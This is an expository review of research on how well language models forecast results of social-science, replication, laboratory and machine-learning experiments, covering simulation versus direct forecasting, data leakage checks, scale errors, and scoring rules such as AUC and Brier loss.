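A large language model can forecast the effect of any treatment that a researcher can describe in words, even if the researcher has no data from similar experiments. Its training text includes many reports of past studies, so tests of its forecasts have to guard against data leakage.

### Simulating participants or asking for the effect

To simulate an experiment, a researcher gives a language model a short description of a person, including details such as age, sex, education and political views, followed by the message that one group in the experiment reads and the question that comes after it. The model generates an answer that person might give. The researcher repeats this for many descriptions in every condition, averages the answers in each condition, and subtracts the control group's average from the treatment group's. The researcher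 uses this difference as the forecast instead of asking the model to estimate the effect directly.

Researchers can instead give the model the study plan and ask it to predict the effect. This suits treatments that are hard to present as text, such as a year of tutoring, and the model can also state how uncertain it is. In an early test, *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) asked two models to forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's combined forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual effects, compared with 0.87 for those of 119 human experts and 0.07 for those of the older GPT-3.5. However, all of these effects came from a single study, and correlation does not measure whether forecasts are consistently too large or too small.

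### GPT-4 and 70 survey experiments

Ashokkumar and colleagues tested simulation with language models on 70 preregistered American survey experiments with nationally representative samples. The experiments had 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects in total. The main model was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and is now several generations old. Its forecasts correlated strongly with the actual effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Models that anyone can download also did well.

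*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study with slightly different data, reported a correlation of 0.85. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reanalyzed the forecasts released with the final version and found a correlation of 0.81 across the 156 comparisons for which the original experimenters had stated a hypothesis.

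Ashokkumar and colleagues also collected 606 effects from 15 megastudies, in which researchers test many treatments at once. GPT-4's correlations were lower for these effects, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. The correlations were probably lower partly because the treatments in a megastudy usually aim at the same outcome and have similar effects, so sampling error accounts for more of the differences between them.

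GPT-4 also overestimated effects in the 70 survey experiments. Its forecasts were about twice as large as the real results, according to the economist Steve Bickley. Shao and colleagues found that this left the forecasts only slightly better in squared error than predicting no effect, with an out-of-sample R² of 0.10. When they multiplied the forecasts for each study by a factor estimated from the other studies, the R² rose to 0.66.

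These figures fit together. Suppose that r is the correlation, measured around zero instead of around the averages, and s is the typical size of the forecasts divided by the typical size of the results. The R² against a forecast of no effect is then

R² = 2rs − s²

With r = 0.81 and R² = 0.10, s, the ratio of the forecasts' spread to that of the actual effects, is about 1.56. Multiplying the forecasts by r/s, or about 0.52, maximizes R², raising it to r², or 0.66. Halving GPT-4's forecasts therefore removes most of the error that comes from their being too large, and the factor also worked on studies not used to estimate it.

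Shao and colleagues also show how easily a simulation can seem to agree with an experiment. Researchers often call a forecast equivalent to a result if the 90 percent interval for the difference between them lies within a chosen margin. With a margin of 0.20 SD, GPT-4's original forecasts passed this test on 58 of the 156 comparisons, but a forecast of no effect passed on 72. For example, if an experiment finds an effect of 0.05 SD with a standard error of 0.06, the interval for a forecast of zero runs from about −0.05 to 0.15 SD, so the forecast passes.

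GPT-4 passed in 16 comparisons where a forecast of no effect failed. A simulation of random noise around zero would have done so in fewer than two, so GPT-4 had real information about the effects. The count of 58 would not have been evidence of this.

Other tests have looked at whether simulations reproduce a study's conclusions. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes earlier work in which GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects in dozens of psychology experiments, but only 46 to 63 percent of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. The simulations also often found significant effects where the original studies had found none.

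### Realistic answers and wrong effects

A simulation can give unrealistic answers and still get the effect right. Suppose the average answer on a 100-point scale is 50 in the control group and 54 in the treatment group. One simulation gives 70 and 74, so it is 20 points too high for both groups but correctly estimates the 4-point effect. Another gives 50 and 62. Its answers are much closer to the real ones, but its estimate of the effect is 12 points, three times the true effect.

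In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested whether simulations with more realistic answers also estimate effects more accurately. They simulated 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 treatments intended to change people's views and behavior on climate change. They compared three small, older language models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) with two regressions fitted to human answers.

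On a 100-point scale, the language models missed individual answers by 24.3 to 26.1 points on average, and the regressions missed by 23.0 and 23.7. The language models' errors on treatment effects were about twice as large as the regressions', at 8.7 to 9.4 points compared with 4.3 to 4.4. The regressions had the advantage of real data from people, but a researcher who looked only at individual answers would have thought the two methods almost equally good. Across countries, the correlation between errors on individual answers and errors on treatment effects was only 0.10.

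Choosing the prompt that best predicts individual answers could make predictions of treatment effects worse. Li and Ji found that showing the models answers from similar respondents gave the smallest individual errors for all three models, but increased the error in treatment effects in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. A prompt that led the models through a psychological theory of environmental behavior reduced that error in eight of the nine.

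Behavior was harder to simulate than opinions. The correlation between belief in climate change and taking action was only 0.11 among real participants but 0.39 among GPT-4o-mini's simulated ones. Li and Ji suggest that the models partly infer people's actions from their opinions. If so, simulations would overstate how much a message that changes minds also changes behavior.

The vaccination trials in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* show a similar problem. Models without extra training missed the vaccination rates of individual groups by as much as 75 percentage points. Three of the four downloadable models also predicted that vaccination would rise steeply with income and education, which was barely true of the real participants. Only one of the four came close to the treatment effects in the Swedish trial, by predicting that about 2 percent of people in every group would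 get vaccinated. This amounts to predicting no effect, and it was close because most of the real effects were small.

Newer models can also underestimate treatment effects. Shao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, to simulate an experiment with 4,003 Americans. Treated participants were told that 79 percent of Americans think people in the country should try to fight global warming. This raised their estimates of how many others support climate action by 0.351 SD, but the effect on Sonnet's simulated participants was only 0.065 SD, about a fifth as large. Four other models also underestimated the effect. Sonnet came much closer on intentions to speak out, predicting an effect of 0.028 SD when the actual effect was 0.007 SD, but a forecast of no effect would have been more accurate.

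### Forecasts from registered plans

Vivalt, who asked for effects directly, started with 100 candidate studies that had registered plans or descriptions and kept 39 papers. Claude Opus 5 turned the plans into forecasting questions, and GPT-6 Astra checked the questions. Neither model received the papers with the results.

Each question specifies a treatment, a comparison group, an outcome and a unit. One question, for example, is how much a set of pricing offers changes the probability that a shop visitor buys something, in percentage points. The plans produced 14,103 questions. In a separate step, Vivalt extracted the results from the papers and paired each question with the closest result, which left 5,307 pairs. She could express 3,171 of these in SD units. After removing poor matches and results that were not treatment effects, she had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The reviews of the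 matches were blind to the forecasts, so they could not favor questions that a model had answered well.

Only about a tenth of the original questions were left. Many plans list outcomes that the paper never reports, or reports in a different form, so nobody can score forecasts of them. If researchers tend to leave out disappointing outcomes, the remaining questions involve larger effects than the full list.

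For each question, the models gave an average and a range that should contain the result 80 percent of the time. The table covers the 862 questions from May onward, the only ones that can test GPT-6 Astra. Its last column covers only the 538 of these that have a standard error.

| Forecaster | Median absolute error (SD) | MAE (SD) | MSE | MSE corrected for sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 | 0.015 |
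| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| No effect | not reported | not reported | 0.040 | 0.038 |

GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 39 percent lower than that of the average of the other papers and 47 percent lower than that of a forecast of no effect. Its lead over the average was only 20 percent in mean absolute error. Weighting questions equally, instead of papers, reduces the lead in mean squared error to 36 percent.

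GPT-6 Astra typically missed the true effect by about 0.12 SD, the square root of its unrounded corrected MSE of 0.0145. The same calculation gives 0.20 SD for a forecast of no effect, which is the typical size of the true effects. A forecaster this accurate can usually tell a large effect from a negligible one, but someone using it to plan the size of an experiment could still be badly wrong.

These forecasts also had a much smaller scale error than GPT-4's simulations. When GPT-6 Astra's forecast was 0.10 SD higher for one question than for another, the result was about 0.086 SD higher on average. For GPT-4's simulations, the same gap would have corresponded to a difference of roughly 0.05 SD in the results. This may be because the newer model is better, because Vivalt asked for the effect directly, or because the experiments were different. Only a test of both methods with the same model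 and experiments could separate these explanations.

The differences between recent models are too small to rank them. On the May papers, GPT-6 Astra had an MSE of 0.0213, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 had MSEs between 0.0226 and 0.0235. On the papers from February onward, Claude Fable 5's MSE changed from 0.0323 to 0.0296 when it was sent identical requests a second time, a larger difference than the gap between the best and worst of these five models on the May papers. GPT-5.1, an older model, did clearly worse, with an MSE of 0.0299.

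For these five models, the stated 80 percent ranges contained between 74.7 and 82.9 percent of the results, so they were about the right width. GPT-5.1's ranges were too narrow and contained only 65.3 percent. Predictions with wider ranges also had larger errors, so a researcher can use the widths to find the questions that most need an experiment. A funder looking for a few exceptional programs might choose by the top of the range instead of the average, which would change between 21 and 40 percent of the choices in the top tenth.

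Vivalt compares the models only with statistical baselines. No people forecast the same questions, so her study can't show whether language models predict economics experiments better than economists do. Comparing the models' error rates with those from the Social Science Prediction Platform wouldn't settle this either, because its forecasters answered questions about other studies, which could be easier or harder to predict.

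### Data leakage

Data leakage can be indirect, since a news story or a later paper that cites a study may reveal its result. Researchers can check for it in several ways, but each has gaps.

The most common check is to use only results from after the training cutoff. This requires an accurate date, and companies report their cutoffs in different ways. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gives a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of May 2025 and a training data cutoff of August 2025. The later date is safer because the model may have read some text from the months in between.

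A result may also become public long before the paper does. Vivalt found results from supposedly new studies in seminar abstracts, presentation slides, an earlier program report and comments to the media. She excluded a whole paper if even one of its results had appeared early.

Some registered plans contain clues about the results. A plan for a study of nursing home admissions reported racial differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points in a pilot. Using pilot results is fair, since a human expert reading the plan would see them too, but it makes the task easier than forecasting an untested idea. When Vivalt removed every paper with pilot findings or similar information from the May sample, 16 papers and 235 questions remained. GPT-6 Astra's MSE rose to 0.025, but that of a forecast of no effect rose to 0.049, so the model's relative lead was about the same as before.

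If GPT-4 had merely remembered results, it should have done much worse on unpublished studies than on published ones. In the 2024 version of their study, Hewitt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 for unpublished studies, slightly higher than the 0.85 for all studies. In the final version, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported that correlations remained high for studies that had not been posted publicly by the model's training cutoff. This is good evidence against simple recall, although the two groups of studies may differ in other ways.

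Another way to check for leaks is to drop the studies that a model predicted best. A prediction based on a leaked result should have an error close to zero, so if leaks explained the model's lead, the lead should disappear without these studies. Vivalt removed the best-predicted papers one by one, up to about half of the sample, and recalculated the baseline each time. Every model still beat this baseline, the average of the other papers. The test is strict because it also removes studies that the model predicted well without a leak. However, it would miss a partial leak, such as training data that said a program "worked" but not by how much.

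Researchers can ask a model what it knows about a study, but a model can recognize a study without being able to reproduce its results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognized the global warming experiment in all 20 attempts by Shao and colleagues, but it did not reproduce the 79 percent figure at the center of the treatment. Batistoni and colleagues found the Swedish vaccination trial in OLMo 2's publicly released training data, but the model failed to reproduce the trial's results.

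They found a more suspicious pattern with GPT-4o. It predicted that a cash payment would raise vaccination by 4.2 percentage points, which matches the published estimate. The effect was 4.7 points among the participants whom Batistoni and colleagues had set aside for testing. The half-point gap could be chance, but a correct forecast from a model trained after publication is weak evidence that it can predict new results.

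The cleanest solution is to collect forecasts before the result exists. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that questions about future events carry no risk of this kind of contamination. Researchers could record a model's forecast when they register an experiment's plan.

### How many data points a language model is worth

Someone deciding whether to collect data needs to know how much data a language model can replace, which is what the equivalent sample size of Gao and colleagues measures. As a formula, it is

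N* = min {N : e(N) ≤ e(LLM)}

Here e(N) is the expected error of a model trained on N cases and e(LLM) is the error of the language model. To estimate e(N), they divide the data into blocks of N people, train a model on each block, test it on everyone else and average the errors. They repeat this with larger blocks until the average error falls to e(LLM).

Gao and colleagues used the 2021 wave of an American household survey. They described each respondent to GPT-4 and asked it, for example, whether that person owned a home or rented. The survey data came out in October 2024, after GPT-4's cutoff of April 2023. The table shows the lower limit, at the 95 percent confidence level, on the number of people a trained model needs to match GPT-4.

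| Outcome | GPT-4's error | Needed by a penalized regression | Needed by a random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home ownership | 24% wrong | 676 | 590 |
| Drinking | 40% wrong | 59 | 41 |
| Hourly wage | RMSE of 12.50 dollars | 20 | 17 |
| Smoking | 23% wrong | 1 | 1 |

The error rate alone is a misleading measure of how informative GPT-4's predictions were. GPT-4 made the fewest mistakes about smoking, but its predictions there were worth no more than a single survey response. Most respondents presumably don't smoke, so a forecaster can be right most of the time by guessing that nobody does. GPT-4 made almost the same number of mistakes about home ownership, but those predictions were worth several hundred responses.

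These figures concern facts about individuals. Gao and colleagues also define an equivalent sample size for treatment effects, but they have not yet estimated one. Because nobody can observe the effect on a single person, they use a transformed outcome. If half the participants receive the treatment, the researcher multiplies each treated person's outcome by 2 and each untreated person's by −2. If a treated person visits the doctor three times and a similar untreated person visits twice, the transformed outcomes are 6 and −4. Their average is 1, the difference between the two people's visits.

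Researchers can train a model to predict these transformed values and score a language model on the same values. The transformation makes the outcomes much noisier, so the estimates would probably be imprecise unless the trial were very large.

For forecasts of whole experiments, it is natural to measure the equivalent sample size in earlier experiments. Vivalt's results can be used to calculate it roughly for the simplest possible trained model, which forecasts the average of the other papers. With 20 other papers, this model's MSE was 0.0348. Even with an unlimited number of papers, its MSE would still be about 0.033, well above GPT-6 Astra's 0.0213. The equivalent sample size is therefore infinite, as can happen with a very restrictive model. A model that used the type of program and outcome would be a fairer comparison.

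For the vaccination trials, researchers can also measure a simulation's usefulness by how many extra participants it replaces when combined with real data. In the Swedish sample of 1,657 people that Batistoni and colleagues used for this, the best predictions added as much precision as about 250 more participants. Those predictions came from models trained on a pilot of the trial, but a simple regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccination did almost as well.

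### Simulated groups

Experiments on groups that talk before they decide are expensive to run. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulates three foreign policy experiments that other researchers published in 2022. The first tests whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved. The second tests whether a military incident seems more deliberate when it causes deaths. The third tests whether people judge the same peace proposal differently when it comes from an adversary instead of their own side.

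The original participants had decided alone, in groups of equals, or in groups with a leader who listened to advisers. Zhu and colleagues replaced every participant with a copy of GPT-4o and gave each copy a description based on the original survey. The copies discussed the problem in a shared chat and then recorded their decisions. The researchers used the median answer for groups of equals and the leader's answer for groups with a leader.

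The simulated effect had the same direction as the human one in five of the six group comparisons. Coin flips would do at least this well about 11 percent of the time, so the evidence is encouraging but weak. In four of the six, the simulated and human effects also agreed on whether the effect was statistically significant. The experiments were public before OpenAI released GPT-4o, and the effect of describing a choice as lives lost is a textbook finding in psychology, so the model may have learned the expected results from its training data.

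The simulations did not identify which people respond more strongly. In 108 checks on whether personal characteristics change the effect, the simulations missed all six differences that were significant among humans and found eleven that were not. In the other 91 checks, neither humans nor simulations showed a significant difference. In the experiments with individuals, Zhu and colleagues also combined the simulated answers with a quarter of the human results. This barely reduced the mean absolute error, from 0.086 for the human results alone to 0.085.

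Shao and colleagues used a different group task, in which five people each hold some facts that the others lack. In the human experiment, an AI facilitator increased the number of facts groups brought up by 2.9, out of 30. The simulated effect was 1.0 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, 1.4 with Qwen and −1.8 with Mistral.

Sonnet could hardly have matched the human result. Its simulated groups already mentioned 27.2 of the 30 facts without a facilitator, so a facilitator could add at most 2.8. Errors in the simulated level cancel out of the estimated effect only if the scale leaves room for the treatment to work.

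### Parity with top forecasters on general events

Language models have a longer record on general events, such as elections, interest rates and sports results. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding results in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best language model.

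By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi AI's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models.

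The superforecasters in this comparison last answered in 2024, so they and the newest systems did not answer the same questions. Many tests of experimental forecasts have the same weakness. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for this statistically but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally work in teams and update as they go. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is reasonable. *Not So Fast* also points out that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model had seen. A system that repeats the market price will look like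 an excellent forecaster without adding any information.

Models can rarely copy a market forecast for a new experiment, because no market sets a price on its result. Forecasting treatment effects is therefore a harder test of a model's own knowledge, and success on general events may not carry over. Vivalt cites the ForecastBench result as a reason for optimism about experiments. However, her models had no web access, while the ForecastBench systems can search for the latest news, which is much less useful for predicting the difference between two randomly assigned groups.

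## Predicting replications, laboratory findings and machine-learning scores

Researchers have also asked people and models to predict whether a published finding will replicate, which of several results a laboratory obtained, and what score a machine-learning experiment will produce. Each kind of question needs its own loss function, and the choice of loss affects how experts and models compare.

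### Whether a finding replicates

Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, fitted statistical models to 131 replications from four large projects in psychology and economics. Of these, 56 succeeded, meaning they found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original study. The models, of which a random forest performed best, used facts available before the replication, such as the original study's sample size and effect size, the number of authors and the length of the paper.

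One way to score such forecasts is accuracy, the share of studies for which the forecaster gave the actual outcome more than a 50 percent chance. The random forest's accuracy was 70 percent. But someone who predicted that every replication would fail would have been right 57 percent of the time, and an algorithm tuned for accuracy might learn this useless rule. Altmejd and colleagues therefore tuned theirs for the area under the curve (AUC), the measure of ranking used in the medical reviews.

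Suppose three studies that replicated had forecasts of 80, 60 and 40 percent, and two that failed had forecasts of 55 and 20 percent. Pairing each success with each failure gives six pairs. The success has the higher forecast in five of them, so the AUC is 0.83. AUC stands for "area under the curve." The curve plots the share of successes with forecasts above a cutoff against the share of failures above it, as the cutoff for predicting success moves from 100 percent down to 0. This area equals the share of correctly ordered pairs.

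The random forest had an AUC of 0.77. AUC does not measure errors of scale. Halving all five forecasts in the example leaves the AUC at 0.83 but lowers accuracy from 60 to 40 percent, because every study then seems likely to fail. Such errors matter to a journal editor who asks for a new replication whenever the forecast is below 70 percent, a use that Altmejd and colleagues suggest.

They estimated both figures by cross-validation, but they also used the held-out studies to choose among algorithms, which tends to overstate the chosen algorithm's performance. As a stricter test, they registered forecasts for 21 papers from *Nature* and *Science* before other researchers ran the replications. The model predicted 71 percent of the outcomes correctly, with an AUC of 0.73.

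The model was compared with prediction markets, in which scientists trade contracts that pay out if a study replicates, so the price serves as a forecast. For the 55 studies in the training data that also had a market, the markets were right 65.5 percent of the time, slightly less often than the model. The claim that the model matches scientists rests on this comparison. But when Altmejd and colleagues added the markets from two later projects, the total was 76 correct out of 104, so the markets must have been right about 40 of the 49 later studies, or 82 percent.

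The markets also did better on the 21 registered studies. Their mean absolute error was 0.30, compared with 0.35 for a survey of the same kind of researchers and 0.43 for the model. However, absolute error is a poor loss for probabilities because it rewards overconfidence. Someone who believes that a study has a 70 percent chance of replicating expects an error of 0.42 if they report 70 percent, but only 0.30 if they report 100 percent. The Brier loss would give a fairer comparison. Overconfidence probably does not explain the whole gap, though. When the model and the market predicted different outcomes, the model had often wrongly predicted a failure.

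Traders could read the papers and the replication plans, while the model had the results of past replications. In those results, only 8 of the 41 studies that tested an interaction between variables replicated, compared with 48 of the other 90. Traders could have known about this pattern, but the model was certain to use it.

Even a perfect forecaster would not reach 100 percent accuracy. If a replication has a 90 percent chance of detecting a real effect, someone who knows that the effect is real will still be wrong one time in ten. Altmejd and colleagues calculate that an accuracy of 69 percent is 38 percent of the way from guessing to 100 percent accuracy, but 48 percent of the way from guessing to a ceiling of 90 percent. Adjusting for the ceiling is the same idea as completeness.

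A yes-or-no forecast also doesn't show how much of the original effect remains, which was about half on average in the replications. The model that predicted this share had an R² of 0.19 in cross-validation but 0.07 on the registered studies, where it often predicted close to one half. That is a sensible prediction when little is known, but it was far off for studies whose effects vanished.

### Replication forecasts since 2019

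SCORE, a program funded by the American defense research agency DARPA, has since produced many more replications. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers 274 claims from 164 papers, and 151 of the claims (55 percent) replicated by the criterion that Altmejd and colleagues used. The researchers also tried other definitions of success, 13 in all, and their estimated replication rates ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. A forecaster who predicted that every claim would replicate could therefore score well or badly depending on the definition, and a model trained on one definition may do badly on another.

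SCORE also collected people's forecasts. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, from the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, reports that these forecasts were right 76 percent of the time with one collection method and 78 percent with another. Both figures are probably a little high because they come from each method's best-performing metric.

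Three automated systems, described by Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, did much worse. They were designed to predict experts' assessments instead of the replication results. One was a market in which programs traded instead of people. The systems reproduced the spread of human judgments modestly well but could not predict which claims would replicate. In the studies by Goldberg and others, models that copied a judge usually beat the judge, but those judges worked from a short list of numbers that the model also had. The experts in SCORE could read whole papers, so a model that copied them could easily miss what made their forecasts accurate. Andrew Tyner, one of the SCORE researchers, told The New York Times (2026) that the automated predictions were "still not that impressive".

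In 2025, the Center for Open Science opened the problem to outside teams, who could use language models or any other automated method. It gave them results from earlier replications and asked for the probability that each new claim would replicate. The table combines figures from the center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* and *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. Its last column compares the fifth of claims with the highest forecasts to the fifth with the lowest.

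| Round | Claims scored | Share that replicated | Teams with a Brier loss below 0.25 | Gap in replication rate, top fifth minus bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

Forecasting 50 percent every time gives a Brier loss of 0.25. The first round's rules allowed each team up to three sets of forecasts, and the center scores each team by its best set, which slightly favors the teams. This makes their failure in the first round more convincing and their success in the second a little less convincing.

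The Brier loss has three parts. Uncertainty is the loss from forecasting the overall replication rate for every claim. Resolution measures how much replication rates differ between claims with high and low forecasts, and it lowers the loss. Calibration error measures how far the forecast probabilities are from the actual rates, and it raises the loss. Suppose a team sorts claims into two halves, of which 61 and 29 percent replicate. Uncertainty is about 0.248 and resolution is 0.026. If the team forecasts 70 percent for the first half and 30 percent for the second, its calibration error is 0.004 and its Brier loss is 0.226. If it forecasts 90 and 10 percent, its calibration error is 0.060 and its loss is 0.282, which is worse than forecasting 50 percent every time. The AUC is the same in both cases.

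Something like this probably happened in the third round. The teams could still distinguish fairly well between claims that replicated and claims that didn't, but claims with very high forecasts replicated much less often than the forecasts implied. The center suggests that teams had learned to expect the replication rates of the first two rounds. A team that forecast a 55 percent chance of replication for every claim in the third round would have had a loss of 0.256. That round's claims also came from a different project, on health behavior, and there were only 41 of them.

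The center considers a Brier loss consistently below 0.20 necessary for practical use. The challenge tested only automated forecasts, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better on the same claims. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites recent evidence that averaged forecasts from language models can match or approach those of human crowds, but also notes that large studies of crowd forecasts have found problems with calibration.

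### Choosing between two abstracts

In 2024, a test called BrainBench suggested that language models were already far better than scientists at predicting laboratory findings. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and wrote a second version of each, with a different result but the same background and methods. For example, an edit might swap the roles of two brain regions or turn a decrease into an increase. The task was to pick the real abstract.

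The 171 neuroscientists who passed the checks were right 63.4 percent of the time, and the 15 language models averaged 81.4 percent. Counting only the fifth of human answers with the highest self-rated expertise for each abstract raised accuracy only to 66.2 percent. Some of the models had only 7 billion adjustable parameters, yet they performed about as well as larger ones.

The loss is zero-one with two options, so a random guess has a 50 percent chance of being correct. Because the loss doesn't measure effect size, a forecaster could score 100 percent without knowing whether a drug changed a cell's activity by 2 percent or 200 percent.

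BrainBench may only partly measure forecasting. Luo and colleagues measured the perplexity of each version of an abstract, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the words in a text. They counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, rather than asking the model for a prediction. A model could therefore score well because the edited versions read slightly less naturally. To test for this, they gave the models only the sentences that contained the altered results, and accuracy fell sharply. The models were therefore using the rest of the abstract, but they may have been checking whether its parts fit together rather than predicting the result.

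The rest of an abstract contains more information than a forecaster would normally have, because scientists write abstracts after they know the results and choose background facts that lead up to the finding. For example, an abstract that opens with a brain region's role in memory is more likely to report that the region matters. Editing can also leave clues. The instructions that Luo and colleagues gave GPT-4 for writing additional test items list past mistakes, such as edits that contradicted the conclusion or left a related sentence unchanged. Human reviewers checked every item, but a model may detect inconsistencies that a reviewer misses.

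Memorization of the results is a less likely explanation. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, and a small model trained from scratch on only neuroscience papers, with the test items excluded, also beat the human experts. BrainBench is therefore good evidence that language models learn patterns in how neuroscience findings turn out. To test whether they can forecast an experiment's result from its plan, researchers need questions written without knowledge of the results.

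### Physics, biology and chemistry experiments

Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, came closer to this. They hired scientists to turn 405 results from papers published after March 31, 2025, into prediction questions. Each question describes the setup and the measurements and asks for the outcome. Half concern biology, and the rest are split between physics and chemistry. Fifteen language models, with web search switched off, and a separate group of experts made the predictions.

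The models answered 14 to 26 percent of the questions correctly, and the experts about 20 percent. About 40 percent of the questions were multiple-choice with three or four options, so a forecaster who guessed on those and got everything else wrong would score about 10 to 13 percent overall. The strongest models in the test, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are now about a year old, so newer ones may do better.

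Every type of question uses zero-one loss, so a near miss counts as wrong, even though it might be very useful to an experimenter choosing between designs. One numerical question asks how far the signal from an optical device drifted over 16 minutes. The accepted answers run from 7.2 to 8.8 decibels, a range the question writers set by default because the original paper gave no margin of error. A forecast of 9 gets the same score as a forecast of 90. Another question, about fear in mice, has seven separate points that an answer should contain. A language model judged written answers to questions like this as right or wrong, with no partial credit.

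Question format also affects the results. When Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from multiple-choice questions and asked for written answers, almost every model became less accurate. Recognizing a correct result is easier than producing one, which is another reason to expect lower scores outside BrainBench.

The more important finding is that the experts could tell which results they were likely to predict correctly, and the models could not. Both rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts were right on about 5 percent of the questions they rated lowest and about 80 percent of those they rated highest. The models were right on about 20 percent whatever rating they gave. The models were also more accurate on the questions that the experts had rated as feasible, so the experts' ratings identified questions that were easier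 in general.

Sehwag and colleagues call this calibration, but a rating from 1 to 5 is not a probability. Their test is closer to resolution, since it shows whether forecasters can separate the cases they will get right from those they will get wrong. This is useful in a laboratory, where a team could skip only the experiments with the highest rating, relying on forecasts that are right four times in five, and run the rest. However, few questions can have had the highest rating. If the experts were right on at least 5 percent of the questions at every other rating, the highest rating can cover at most about a fifth of the questions. A larger share would put overall accuracy above 20 percent.

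The models may have failed partly because they did not express what they know. In BrainBench, the models' accuracy rose with their confidence, but Luo and colleagues calculated confidence from the difference in perplexity instead of asking for a rating. They argue that asking models questions in ordinary language gives less reliable judgments. In Vivalt's study of economics experiments, however, newer models stated ranges whose widths were a useful guide to their errors. The SciPredict result therefore applies to verbal ratings by the models tested, and not necessarily to language models in general.

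### Scores of machine-learning experiments

The result of a machine-learning experiment is often a single score that a computer can calculate within hours or days. Jaffe and Sherburn asked language models to predict such scores in their October 2026 benchmark, TasteVal, which covers 1,173 experiments from 120 research runs on four tasks. In each run, a person or a model had proposed one experiment after another to improve a system. The forecasting model read the task, the earlier experiments in the run with their scores, and the description of the next experiment.

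Jaffe and Sherburn's loss is a scaled absolute error, which divides each miss by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run. If scores had typically moved by 0.02 and the forecast was off by 0.01, the scaled error is 0.5. They cap the error at 2, so misses of two and fifty times the typical change count the same. The cap keeps a few very bad forecasts from dominating the average, but it also hides how often a forecaster makes them.

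| Forecast | Mean scaled error |
|---|---|
| Same score as the previous experiment | 0.608 |
| Best score so far in the run | 0.561 |
| Lower bound from noise in training and scoring | 0.211 |

The best models have closed about half the gap between the first baseline and the lower bound, which puts their error at roughly 0.41. They have closed about 43 percent of the gap from the second baseline, which is harder to beat. The error has fallen steadily but slowly, by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. If that trend continued, models would close 90 percent of the gap by late 2030.

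Jaffe and Sherburn scored no human predictions in this test. TasteVal does compare people with models, but on experimental design. Its 24 human experts worked on the same tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached comparable results with 2.3 times less computing time than the best expert attempt on each task. Someone who designs good experiments presumably has some idea of how they will turn out, but they could also succeed by testing many ideas with little computing time or by stopping poor ones early. The result does not show that Opus 5.5 forecasts scores better than the experts would.

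In the same month, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) studied a similar question in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* They had three language models propose and carry out 288 changes to programs for eight past machine-learning competitions. Half of the changes were meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models then read the existing program, its score and the planned change, and predicted the new score. Excluding failed runs and unusable predictions left 269 changes.

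To put the competitions on one scale, Bansal and colleagues divided each change by the standard deviation of the changes in the same competition. They then fitted a line through each model's forecasts. The first three columns of figures are theirs, and the last is calculated from the first two.

| Model | R² of the fitted line | Slope, forecasts on results | Correct direction | Slope, results on forecasts |
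|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 0.62 |

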